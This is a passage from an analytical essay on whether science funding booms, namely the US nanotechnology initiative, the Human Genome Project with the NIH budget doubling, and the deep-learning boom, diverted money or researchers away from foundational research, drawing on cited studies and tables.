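*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) supports this explanation with a broader study of five groups involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials at first encouraged a wide definition, which brought in money and prestige. The money then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, who stretched the definition further. Eventually the first two groups tried to narrow it because the newcomers threatened their identity and their access to resources. On this account,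 deciding what counted as nanotechnology was partly a way of deciding who would receive funding. But Grodal places futurists among the groups that tried to narrow the field, so the narrowing was not simply a case of scientists excluding them.

Drexler's ideas may have helped raise money that went to others. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who spoke of nanotechnology's industrial potential had molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, his vision helped win funding for the initiative, much as the three military applications had for Strategic Computing, except that this time the money did not go to the promised work. However, the magazine was sympathetic to Drexler, and it is hard to know what legislators thought they were funding.

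The other explanation is that molecular manufacturing was too weak an idea to deserve a programme. Seventeen years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler could not point to a demonstration of its central process at a useful scale. He also said that molecular manufacturing would need a combined engineering effort rather than uncoordinated science projects. Agencies would have had to make a large commitment before anyone had shown that the main parts would work, and they turn down many proposals with better evidence.

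Both explanations are probably partly right. Concern about the budget gave Smalley and his allies a motive for dismissing the idea, but that does not make their objections wrong, and the 2006 committee found real gaps. Its findings did not support Smalley's certainty, however, and a small programme of experiments would have been reasonable in light of them. A long-term project that needs new tools may be unable to produce the demonstrations required for funding without first being funded, but this is equally true of projects that will never work.

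Molecular manufacturing was a long-term engineering goal, closer to fusion power than to curiosity-driven chemistry, so leaving it out of the initiative didn't take money from foundational research. Much of the research the initiative funded was more foundational than Drexler's programme would have been.

### How scientists and companies used the label

In *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, Schummer and Baird (2004) observed that fifteen years earlier people would have associated making new nanometre-scale materials with synthetic chemistry or materials science. In interviews for *Toxicology as a nanoscience*, toxicologists spoke very openly about the temptation to relabel. One German researcher said that an application with the word "nano" was much more likely to succeed than one with the older term "ultrafine". Another said that a European proposal on ultrafine dust would be "old hat", while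 one on nanoparticles would look quite different. These are only a few people's opinions about grant reviewers, but the researchers know the system and were admitting to something slightly embarrassing.

Companies had similar incentives. For *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, mostly in North America and the rest in northern Europe. They checked each firm's products and technology and found that only 31 of the firms worked at 1 to 100 nanometres. The table shows how executives in the two groups used the nanotechnology label.

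| Executives' use of "nanotechnology" | Firms with the capability | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the label | 46% | 25% |
| Used it with some audiences and avoided it with others | more than a third | 46% |
| Rejected the label | the remainder | 29% |

Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a firm's nanotechnology capability and its use of the label. Firms with the capability did claim the label more often, however, and with so few interviews, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The researchers found about two-thirds of the firms through referrals, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Still, the interviews show that some executives used the label loosely. One chief executive, who ran a chemicals business, said, "We can play the nano card as we see fit." Another said his company had been making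 nanotechnology products for 50 years, although nanotechnology had emerged as a separate field only in the last ten.

More than half of the executives whose firms had nanotechnology capability avoided the "nano" label at least some of the time, often because they thought investors would doubt that a "nano" company had anything to sell. A count based on the label would therefore miss some real nanotechnology and include work that did not qualify.

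An earlier count by Woolley suggests that the second error was larger. Of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories, only 298, or 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. Granqvist and colleagues also cite David Berube's book *Nano-Hype* (2006) on how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a firm uses the technology. None of this gives a figure for research grants. Grant reviewers are usually specialists and can recognise an old project more easily than an investor can.

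The government has also applied the label broadly. In its 2026 report, the National Science and Technology Council celebrates the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went to Omar Yaghi and two other scientists for metal-organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny pores. Chemists discovered the first of these in the late 1980s, long before the initiative existed, though several federal agencies later funded Yaghi's work. The same report lists peptides for controlling invasive ants among nanotechnology projects at small businesses. The council also stresses how much artificial intelligence and quantum computing depend on nanotechnology, so the case for supporting the field now rests partly on newer fashions.

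### Papers, patents and the initiative's money

Nanotechnology publications grew along with funding. Annual federal spending on the US National Nanotechnology Initiative roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2010, by which time more than 60 countries had national programmes. Shapira and Wang, in *Follow the money* (2010), found more than 91,500 nanotechnology articles published in the year to July 2009, almost four times as many as in 1998.

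About two-thirds of the articles acknowledged a funder, and ten organisations supported 69% of those. China's main science foundation supported the most, with 10,200 papers, while the US National Science Foundation supported 6,700. But only 4.7% of the Chinese foundation's papers received five or more citations within a year, compared with 11.4% of the American foundation's. Funders that concentrated their money in fewer institutions supported less influential papers. Shapira and Wang suggest that competition between more institutions may lead to better choices.

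These figures show that a few public agencies paid for much of the field, but they are weaker evidence that the agencies created it. In 1998, before the American initiative began, researchers published slightly more than a quarter as many papers. Shapira and Wang also used a broad definition of nanotechnology, and a chemist who started writing "nanoparticle" instead of "colloid" could add to the total without changing experiments. Separating growth from relabelling would require following the same scientists through the boom and comparing their work rather than their wording.

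Jung and Lee (2013), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, come closer to measuring an effect. Using American nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007, they compared how US universities changed after the initiative began with how other research institutions in the United States and abroad changed. This helps remove trends that affected everyone, such as better microscopes. Relative to the other institutions, US universities drew more on knowledge from industry, moved into new technologies less often, worked on a narrower range of subjects and became less likely to produce breakthroughs.

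Jung and Lee's findings are the strongest evidence that the initiative pulled university research towards established lines of work. Patents are a poor measure of foundational research, though, because scientists patent only what might have a use. Relabelling could also explain some of the pattern. If many university researchers began calling routine projects nanotechnology after 2000, the average nanotechnology patent would become less original even if nobody's research had changed. The findings are therefore better evidence of narrower research within nanotechnology than of losses in other fields.

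### Whether other sciences lost money

Funders may also have moved money out of other foundational sciences. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* argues that federal agencies redirected a significant portion of their grants from traditional chemistry, biology and physics to interdisciplinary work. It also argues that a few well-equipped centres received much of the support, while researchers elsewhere had to manage with limited grants. A physicist at a small university could therefore have received less money even if total spending on physics increased.

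The initiative probably did not take funding from chemistry and physics as a whole, since chemists and physicists were among its main beneficiaries. Researchers who studied the structure of materials could often qualify with little change to their work. Those in particle physics, astronomy or the chemistry of large-scale processes were less likely to qualify, so any crowding out would probably appear first in those fields. Comparing their grant success rates before and after 2000 with rates in fields close to nanotechnology would test this better than looking at the initiative's own totals.

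The initiative appears to have mostly funded chemistry, physics and materials science, partly through new projects and partly by relabelling existing work. The amount of new money is uncertain because agencies were already funding such work and each decided for itself what to count as nanotechnology. There is little sign that foundational science lost funding in absolute terms during the growth years before 2010, and some researchers clearly gained. Foundational science more likely suffered through the choice of research subjects, as universities followed industry more closely and agencies favoured large centres.

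## Genomics and the doubling of the NIH budget

In the mid-1980s, long before the nanotechnology initiative, several American biologists proposed that the government pay to read the whole human genome, the roughly three billion pairs of chemical "letters" in a person's DNA. Opponents feared that the Human Genome Project would take money from small laboratories pursuing their own questions. The project officially ran from 1990 to 2003, and in its last five years Congress almost doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Small laboratories later found grants much harder to win, but genomics was at most a minor cause.

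### The argument over a $3 billion project

In June 1986 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert told a meeting that sequencing the human genome would cost about a dollar per pair of letters, or $3 billion. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) describes the uproar that followed and reports that younger scientists were especially worried about their grants. Two years later a National Research Council committee recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years. The total was again $3 billion, but it also covered chromosome maps, new equipment and the genomes of simpler organisms.

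NIH's leaders disagreed about whether to direct genome research. Ruth Kirschstein ran the institute that funded most of the agency's basic genetics research, and she wanted investigators to keep choosing their own subjects. Her staff calculated that NIH was already spending $313 million a year on grants that involved mapping or sequencing genes. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wanted a directed effort to build maps and tools that everyone needed but no single laboratory had reason to make. NIH's director sided with Watson and in 1988 put him in charge of a new genome office.

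Both camps were defending foundational research. A complete genome sequence would be a general resource not aimed at any particular product, even though the project had a deadline and came to resemble a factory. The dispute was about which foundational work to fund, as with ARPA's choice between symbolic AI and neural networks.

Opposition peaked in 1990, when Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah started a letter-writing campaign against the project. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 writers from 33 institutions, all of whom objected to the cost. Some thought the work too repetitive to train young scientists. Many preferred to sequence only the regions linked to disease, since most of the genome was, in the words of Janet Stavnezer of the University of Massachusetts, "junk as far as we can tell". Stavnezer has since called the project important and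 wonderful, but her judgement concerns its results and does not show whether other laboratories lost funding to it.

### Where the genome money came from

NIH's first budget for the Human Genome Project was $17.2 million in 1988. In *The Human Genome Project*, a history based on interviews with many of those involved, Cook-Deegan reports that NIH staff privately estimated that $5 million of this was diverted from existing funds. The rest was nominally new money. But Cook-Deegan thought Congress would probably have given it to NIH even without the project, because congressional staff had treated the genome budget as a minor item and barely remembered it. If so, the project crowded out some other biomedical research.

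By 1990 the genome budget was only $59.5 million, just under 1% of NIH's total. Cook-Deegan estimated that a budget that size could have paid for several hundred ordinary grants. NIH was then supporting about 21,000 research projects, according to Mervis in *Healy Proclaims Her Long-Range Objective*, and was funding about one application in four.

Critics were right that grants had become harder to win. A 1990 report from the National Academies found that federal agencies were supporting more health researchers than ever, but that the number of new awards and the success rate had both fallen. A rough calculation suggests that the genome project could explain only a small part of this. Pennisi reports in *NIH Budget Plan Means Cutbacks For Biomedical Research* that NIH made 4,633 new and competing awards in 1990. Raising the success rate from a quarter to a third would have taken about 1,500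 more awards every year. The genome money might have supported a few hundred grants at a time, and because each lasted several years, perhaps about a hundred could have started in any one year.

At about this time, Mervis reported in *NIH Cuts Back On New And Competitive Grants* that NIH had also chosen to make fewer new awards so that it could pay existing grant holders more. That decision was unrelated to the genome.

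Later figures show no sign that the loss grew. Between 1995 and 1998, NIH's genome budget rose by $65 million, while its spending on R01 grants rose by almost $1.3 billion. The R01, NIH's standard grant for projects proposed by investigators, was the kind of funding that Rechsteiner's supporters wanted to protect. According to Utz, who was writing for the institute that had run the genome project, individual laboratories did much of the genome work under R01s and similar grants.

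The total came close to Gilbert's first guess. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* gives yearly figures that add up to about $3.8 billion for the department and NIH from 1988 to 2003, unadjusted for inflation. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the cost to NIH at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

### The doubling, 1998–2003

NIH's annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. According to Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2023), universities, patients' groups and leaders of both parties supported the increase. Advocates told the public that medical research would reduce the economic cost of disease and help the life science industry grow.

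Some biologists asked for foundational research specifically. In 1993 Michael Bishop, Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus argued in Science that NIH researchers should not have to worry about practical applications, because companies had shown that they could develop the results. Varmus soon became NIH's director and oversaw the start of the doubling.

NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2006) gives the figures for grants in the table below, with money in millions of dollars.

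| Fiscal year | All research grants | R01 grants | R01 share | R01 applications | R01 awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 9,800 | 5,980 | 61.0% | 20,039 | 6,195 | 30.9% |
| 2003 | 18,834 | 10,085 | 53.5% | 24,634 | 7,430 | 30.2% |
| 2005 | 20,333 | 10,668 | 52.5% | 28,423 | 6,463 | 22.7% |

During the doubling, spending on R01 grants rose 69%, or about 50% after inflation, although their share of spending fell. Spending on research centres more than doubled. NIH also issued more calls for research on subjects it had chosen, but project grants won through such calls rose only from 9% to just under 12% of all research grant spending. Investigators who wanted to choose their own subjects were much better off in 2003 than in 1998.

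Genomics accounts for little of the increase. NIH's genome budget rose by about $155 million over the five years, or 1.2% of the agency's roughly $13 billion increase. It also grew more slowly than NIH's overall budget, so its share fell. These figures leave out genomics funded by NIH's other institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute. But even if their genomics spending grew by ten times as much, the total would be only about 13% of the increase. Excitement about the genome may have made legislators more generous towards all medical research. Nobody seems to have measured that effect, and Sampat does not mention it in his account of the campaign.

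### Too many applicants for a flat budget

The large increases stopped after 2003. By then, universities had spent several years expanding because they assumed the increases would continue. *The writing on the wall*, a 2013 commentary, describes how institutions competed by hiring investigators, building laboratories, making salaries depend on NIH grants and taking on more trainees.

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum, who counts the doubling among several cycles of boom and bust in American science, pointed out that research grants pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who later apply for grants of their own. A surge in funding therefore produces a surge in applicants some years later, whether or not there is still money for them. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen drew a similar lesson in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008) and recommended slower, steadier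 budget growth.

NIH's figures fit this sequence. Between 2003 and 2005, R01 applications rose 15% and awards fell 13%, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop in the success rate. But NIH still made slightly more R01 awards in 2005 than in 1998, before the doubling, so the whole drop since 1998 came from extra applications.

The loss later became absolute. NIH's budget stayed flat until 2015 and so lost about a quarter of its buying power, according to the 2016 editorial *Research Funding*. National Science Foundation figures show that the R01 success rate reached a low of 17% in 2013, when NIH made 4,902 awards, a fifth fewer than in 1998. Automatic cuts across the federal government took effect that year, so budget politics partly caused the low.

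Scientists disagreed about who was to blame. UCSF's *NIH wrongly blamed for reduced success rate of grant applications* (2006) reports that Bishop and Varmus, in an editorial that year, called NIH "a victim, not a culprit" and told their colleagues to complain to Congress and the White House instead. By 2014 Varmus and Kirschner, two of the three who had argued for more money in 1993, placed more of the blame on the system itself. With Bruce Alberts and Shirley Tilghman, they warned that too many researchers were competing for too little money. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* reports that about 30 scientific leaders then agreed with them about the problem but not about the remedies, and that a proposal to train fewer doctoral students was especially controversial. In *Five suggestions for substantial NIH reforms* (2016), Rosbash also doubted that a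 bigger budget would be enough.

The effect on foundational research is less clear. Sampat suspects that the aftermath was bad for innovative work, since peer reviewers already tended to be conservative, but acknowledges that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In *Navigating the Future of Health Research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2026) classified more than 26,000 European and American health projects funded since 2008. Somewhat reassuringly, they found that basic biomedical research remained predominant in the NIH programmes they examined.

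In the European Union's collaborative programmes, project descriptions moved sharply towards health systems and policy, while the resulting publications changed much less. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that strategic funding did not displace basic science. But applicants could have produced the same pattern by relabelling their work, and because publications often draw on several grants, a real shift might not show up in them for years.

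### The promise of genomic medicine

The genome project's supporters had promised better medicine as well as knowledge. When researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, many expected a treatment soon. Twenty years later Jack Riordan, one of the gene's discoverers, said that the disease had done more for science than science had done for the disease. In 2010 Gisler and colleagues judged that the genome project had produced little in diagnosis, treatment or drug development.

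In *Deflating the Genomic Bubble* (2011), James Evans and three colleagues wrote that genomics had considerable promise, but warned that exaggerated expectations would damage its credibility and misallocate resources. Much common disease depends on smoking, diet and poverty, and knowing a person's genetic risk does little by itself to change those.

In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), Michael Joyner, Nigel Paneth and John Ioannidis argued that genomics, like stem cells and electronic health records, kept attracting money despite modest effects on public health, partly because so many careers and institutions had come to depend on it. They wanted funders to check big ideas against their original promises and stop paying for those that failed.

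Some of the promised medicine has since arrived. The first drug to act on the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis reached patients in 2012, and a combination approved in 2019 is suitable for about 90% of patients. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely as others to get from clinical trials to approval. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing therapy they designed for his mutation in about six months. He improved, though he still needed other medicine. Nobody yet knows how many patients could receive such treatment.

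Sequencing has become far cheaper. In 2010, Gisler and colleagues thought a $5,000 genome remarkable. By 2025, the American company Ultima Genomics was advertising one for $80, not including interpretation. Hospitals can now sequence a sick child's genome to look for a rare disorder, which would have been unaffordable when Evans and colleagues wrote.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that genomics would deliver little, but they don't resolve the complaint about priorities. Cystic fibrosis drugs can transform the lives of tens of thousands of people, but the same money might have saved more lives if governments had spent it on reducing smoking. The drugs also don't settle the 1990 dispute, because researchers had found the cystic fibrosis gene with the targeted methods that many of the letter writers preferred. The fall in sequencing costs is better evidence for the project's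 supporters, who wanted large-scale work partly because it would improve the technology.

### Why most genes still get little attention

Researchers kept working on much the same genes even after they had a complete list of human genes. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a 2014 study, reported that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to explain the imbalance. They gathered 430 measurable features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its protein a cell makes, and trained a model to predict how many publications there were about it. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings of genes left out of training, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

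| Information given to the model | Match with the real ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 physical, chemical and biological features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| Features plus the year of the first publication on the gene | 0.75 |
| Features plus the number of publications on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

The most useful features were those that made a gene easy to study with older methods. For example, a protein abundant in many tissues is easier to find. Genes discovered early then continued to receive a disproportionate share of research. The 16% of genes with a publication by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The last figure in the table is less impressive than it looks because the same laboratories often study a gene in both mice and people.

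Researchers favour important genes much more strongly than importance alone would justify. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, such as a link to disease in large genetic surveys, but they received 13 times as much attention. NIH funding followed a similar pattern, and a gene's features and research history predicted its funding better than its known links to disease did. Even NIH grants meant for exploratory research showed the same imbalance.

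Stoeger and colleagues suggest several practical reasons. Researchers may lack the chemical tools to study an obscure gene, and a young scientist who chooses one takes a career risk. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a 2024 study, found that experiments measuring thousands of genes at once often pick out neglected ones, but that researchers tend to leave them out when they summarise and write up the results.

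The genome project gave researchers the means to study other topics but didn't change their incentives. The concentration of research goes back to choices made before the project began, so genomics hype cannot be its main cause.

### The social-bubble hypothesis

Gisler and colleagues used the genome project to test a more favourable view of hype. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), Sornette had defined a bubble in human affairs as excessive expectations that lead to unreasonable investment and effort. According to the social-bubble hypothesis, such excess can be useful because enthusiasts encourage one another to commit more money than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify, and society gains something valuable that cautious people would not have funded.

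In 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist, announced that his company, Celera Genomics, would compete with the public Human Genome Project and sequence the genome in three years for $300 million. The public project was breaking up pieces of DNA whose positions on the chromosomes it had already mapped. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and use a computer to fit the fragments together by their overlaps. The public project responded by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rough draft by 2001. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

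Gisler and colleagues also looked for a financial bubble. An index of biotechnology shares almost quadrupled between 1998 and March 2000, and they fitted its price, P, to the curve

ln P(t) = A + B|t − t₍c₎|^α + C|t − t₍c₎|^α cos(ω ln|t − t₍c₎| + φ)

where t₍c₎ is the time at which the bubble ends. When B is negative and α lies between 0 and 1, the first two terms describe a price that climbs more and more steeply as t₍c₎ approaches. The last term adds ripples that come faster and faster. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so a good fit is not very surprising, and accelerating prices don't by themselves prove that investors were paying too much.

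One way to separate genomics from the dot-com boom is to divide the biotechnology index by the Nasdaq. This ratio stayed roughly flat until the end of November 1999, then rose sharply until 7 March 2000. Any bubble specific to biotechnology was therefore brief, and it cannot explain Congress's original decision to fund the genome project, which came more than ten years earlier.

That decision does not look much like a bubble either. Cook-Deegan found that the public knew little about the project in its first years. The National Research Council had reviewed it, and the first appropriation was 0.2 per cent of NIH's budget. In 1987, Gilbert tried and failed to raise money from private investors for a company that would sequence the genome and sell the data. Scientists did exaggerate how soon medical benefits would come, but Gisler and colleagues present no calculation showing that funders with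 realistic expectations would have rejected the project.

NHGRI cites an estimate by the research firm Battelle that every dollar spent on the Human Genome Project had generated $178 of economic output by 2012. This is the best-known estimate of the project's return, but it is too generous to be conclusive because it includes the output of the whole genomics industry, in which companies and later public programmes also invested heavily.

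The hypothesis is more convincing for the project's last five years. Competition from Celera probably sped up the sequencing, and two more years at the 2003 rate would have cost the American government almost $900 million. Gisler and colleagues conclude that private enthusiasm reduced the cost to the public. But annual public spending rose by 44% between 1998 and 2003, partly because the government was competing with Celera, and the final cost was still close to the original estimate.

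In *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), Sornette claims support from William Janeway, who thinks speculators usually arrive after governments have paid for the early science. Genomics followed that order. American private spending on it caught up with government and charitable spending only in 1993, five years after the first federal budgets. Celera restricted commercial use and redistribution of its data, while the public project, funded by taxpayers and charities, released new sequence every day for anyone to use.

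## The deep-learning boom in universities and company laboratories, 2012–2026

Unlike Celera, which had to compete with a public genome project that could match its pace, companies interested in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) faced no such public rival. In 2013, a year after winning the ImageNet contest, Geoffrey Hinton and his two students sold a start-up to Google and joined the company. Yann LeCun soon left his full-time university job to run Facebook's AI laboratory. Companies now employ most American AI researchers and build nearly all the leading models. But university computing departments have more money than they did in 2020, and AI researchers publish far more papers than before the boom. Foundational work could therefore have lost researchers, or become a smaller share of the field, without losing funding.

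### Where AI researchers work

The best evidence on jobs comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by linking publication records to US Census Bureau data on employment and pay. The table gives some of their results, with pay in 2015 dollars.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
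| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% (about 2000) | 32% (about 2020) |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% (about 2000) | 95% (about 2020) |
| University AI researchers leaving for industry each year | 2.2% (about 2010) | 3.4% (about 2021) |
| Annual pay of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Annual pay of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

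The number of AI researchers at universities probably didn't fall, although their share of all AI researchers did. The sample included about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. Using the first and last industry shares in the table, 48% and 68%, gives about 8,100 university researchers in the first period and 8,500 in the second. The actual growth was probably larger, because industry's share was above 48% for most of the first period and below 68% for most of the second.

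Young researchers were the most likely to leave universities for industry, and after 2017 they went increasingly to large, established companies. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

New graduates also moved toward industry. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 42% into academia; by 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia, according to AI Index figures quoted in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The trend may since have slowed. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, an unofficial summary, says the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024 and that they "all entered academia". That can't be true of every graduate, so it presumably refers to the increase.

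The census data stop in 2021, and later evidence on professors comes mostly from journalists. According to 爱范儿, The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies in 2026. Companies have also started hiring well beyond computer science. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that two professors at Stanford's business school are away this year and that the dean has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies.

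Eighty people are few compared with the thousands of AI researchers at universities, and some may return. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who took leave to join AI companies to stay there, because the companies' resources would be hard to give up. His comments appear in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

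### Papers that researchers stop publishing

Researchers who change employers may continue the same work, so counting departures doesn't show how much their research changed. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved from one university to another. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison avoids some of the difference between people who move and people who stay. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and obtaining more than six times as many patents.

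*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar drop using conference papers and online career profiles for 150,000 computer scientists. It compared researchers who joined six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company researchers published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science, relative to the university group.

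Miserocchi and colleagues also examined whether success in AI research itself leads people to join companies. One leading conference publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. The researchers used these to compare accepted and rejected authors among 18,000 first-time authors, giving more weight to rejected authors whose careers and scores resembled those of accepted authors. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about three percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, so companies were often recruiting people before their most productive years.

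By a rough calculation, these moves reduced the number of published papers by about 1,050 a year in AI and 1,980 a year in other, less fashionable areas of computer science. Miserocchi and colleagues warn that the estimate could be too high if researchers publish unusually heavily to attract a job offer, or too low if their output would have kept rising. Some of the missing research may still have been done, since companies keep some of their results secret. Researchers who joined the six companies published more of the most highly cited AI papers but fewer of the most highly cited papers in other areas.

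### Students and start-ups

Professors also teach, so their departure may affect students who never worked with them. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Departures by tenured professors, specialists in deep learning and professors at top universities all had a significant effect.

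Something else could have caused both the professors' departures and the drop in start-ups. For example, a large technology company that opened an office nearby might hire both professors and students who would otherwise have founded companies. Gofman and Jin present evidence that such changes in a city or university are unlikely to explain their results. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was strongest for students who enrolled after the professors had left. Those students could not have followed a professor into a company, so the most likely explanation is that they learned less about AI.

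The study is good evidence that departures harmed teaching, but it measured start-ups, which are a commercial outcome, and not whether the same students did less foundational research. The effect was largest for PhD students, so some loss of research is plausible.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported that October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly in 2026. Journalists attribute the decline in computing to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

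If that explanation is right, the AI boom is discouraging students from learning the science behind it. But most computer science undergraduates never become researchers, and the fall in graduate enrolment has other possible causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 80% in a year, so fewer graduate students may be arriving from abroad too. Some students may also have chosen new degrees with "AI" in the title. BestHub reports that AI-focused graduate programmes grew as computer science enrolment fell.

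### Computing power

Researchers who move to companies often say they want computing power more than money. In 2010 companies built about a tenth of the largest AI models, and by 2021 they were building almost all. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models on a list that Stanford HAI took from the research group Epoch AI, and universities working alone produced one. The list favours models that set records or attract many citations, so it may miss small models built to answer a scientific question. The developers of 80 of the 95 kept their training code private, which makes it harder for outsiders to study how the models work.

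University researchers have far less equipment than company laboratories. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers online. This shortage probably pushes academics away from some foundational questions, such as how a network's abilities change as it grows, because answering them requires training large models. The shortage matters much less for mathematical theory or experiments on small networks.

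Money in general has been less scarce. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments that award PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, or roughly a fifth after inflation. In the final year, the growth went to the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. These figures combine foundational and applied research, so they don't show whether spending on foundational work rose or fell.

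Academics also still write most of the research on large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Companies do not fund most published AI research either. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Companies seem to influence universities more by hiring their researchers and deciding which models exist for academics to study than by funding grants.

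### Whether research topics have narrowed

Even if universities keep their money, a successful method can draw researchers away from its rivals. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, describe how this could happen with deep learning. Good results bring investment in suitable chips and data, which make the method work better, so each researcher has reason to adopt it. The field would benefit from keeping alternatives alive in case deep learning reaches its limits, but few researchers would gain by working on them. Neural networks were themselves a neglected alternative in the 1970s.

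To test for narrowing, the researchers collected the abstracts of AI papers from a large online archive, up to August 2020. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 750 topics. The researchers discarded 193 topics that mostly reflected generic academic phrases. The program then estimated how much of each abstract belonged to each topic.

They measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" depends on how evenly research is spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how much work each receives. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

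D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every pair. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. If each has half the research, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one grows to 90%, D falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, but the Weitzman measure stays the same because both topics are still being studied.

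On the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The results were similar when the researchers used another topic model and another definition of AI, although diversity declined in some of these versions. So the study mostly found that AI research had stopped broadening but was no narrower than before the boom.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of papers with and without company authors, and found that the company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on subjects such as online recommendations, computer vision and the chips used for deep learning, while academics did more on health and on the ethics of AI. The evidence from comparing individual organisations is weaker. After allowing for how much each published, only five of the 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other institutions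 were clearly distinguishable from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. Companies therefore can't be the only cause of narrow research, though elite universities may be narrow partly because they work closely with companies.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Most other research lost share without shrinking, because the conferences were also growing quickly. The number of other papers almost doubled over the same three years, from about 8,400 to 16,100.

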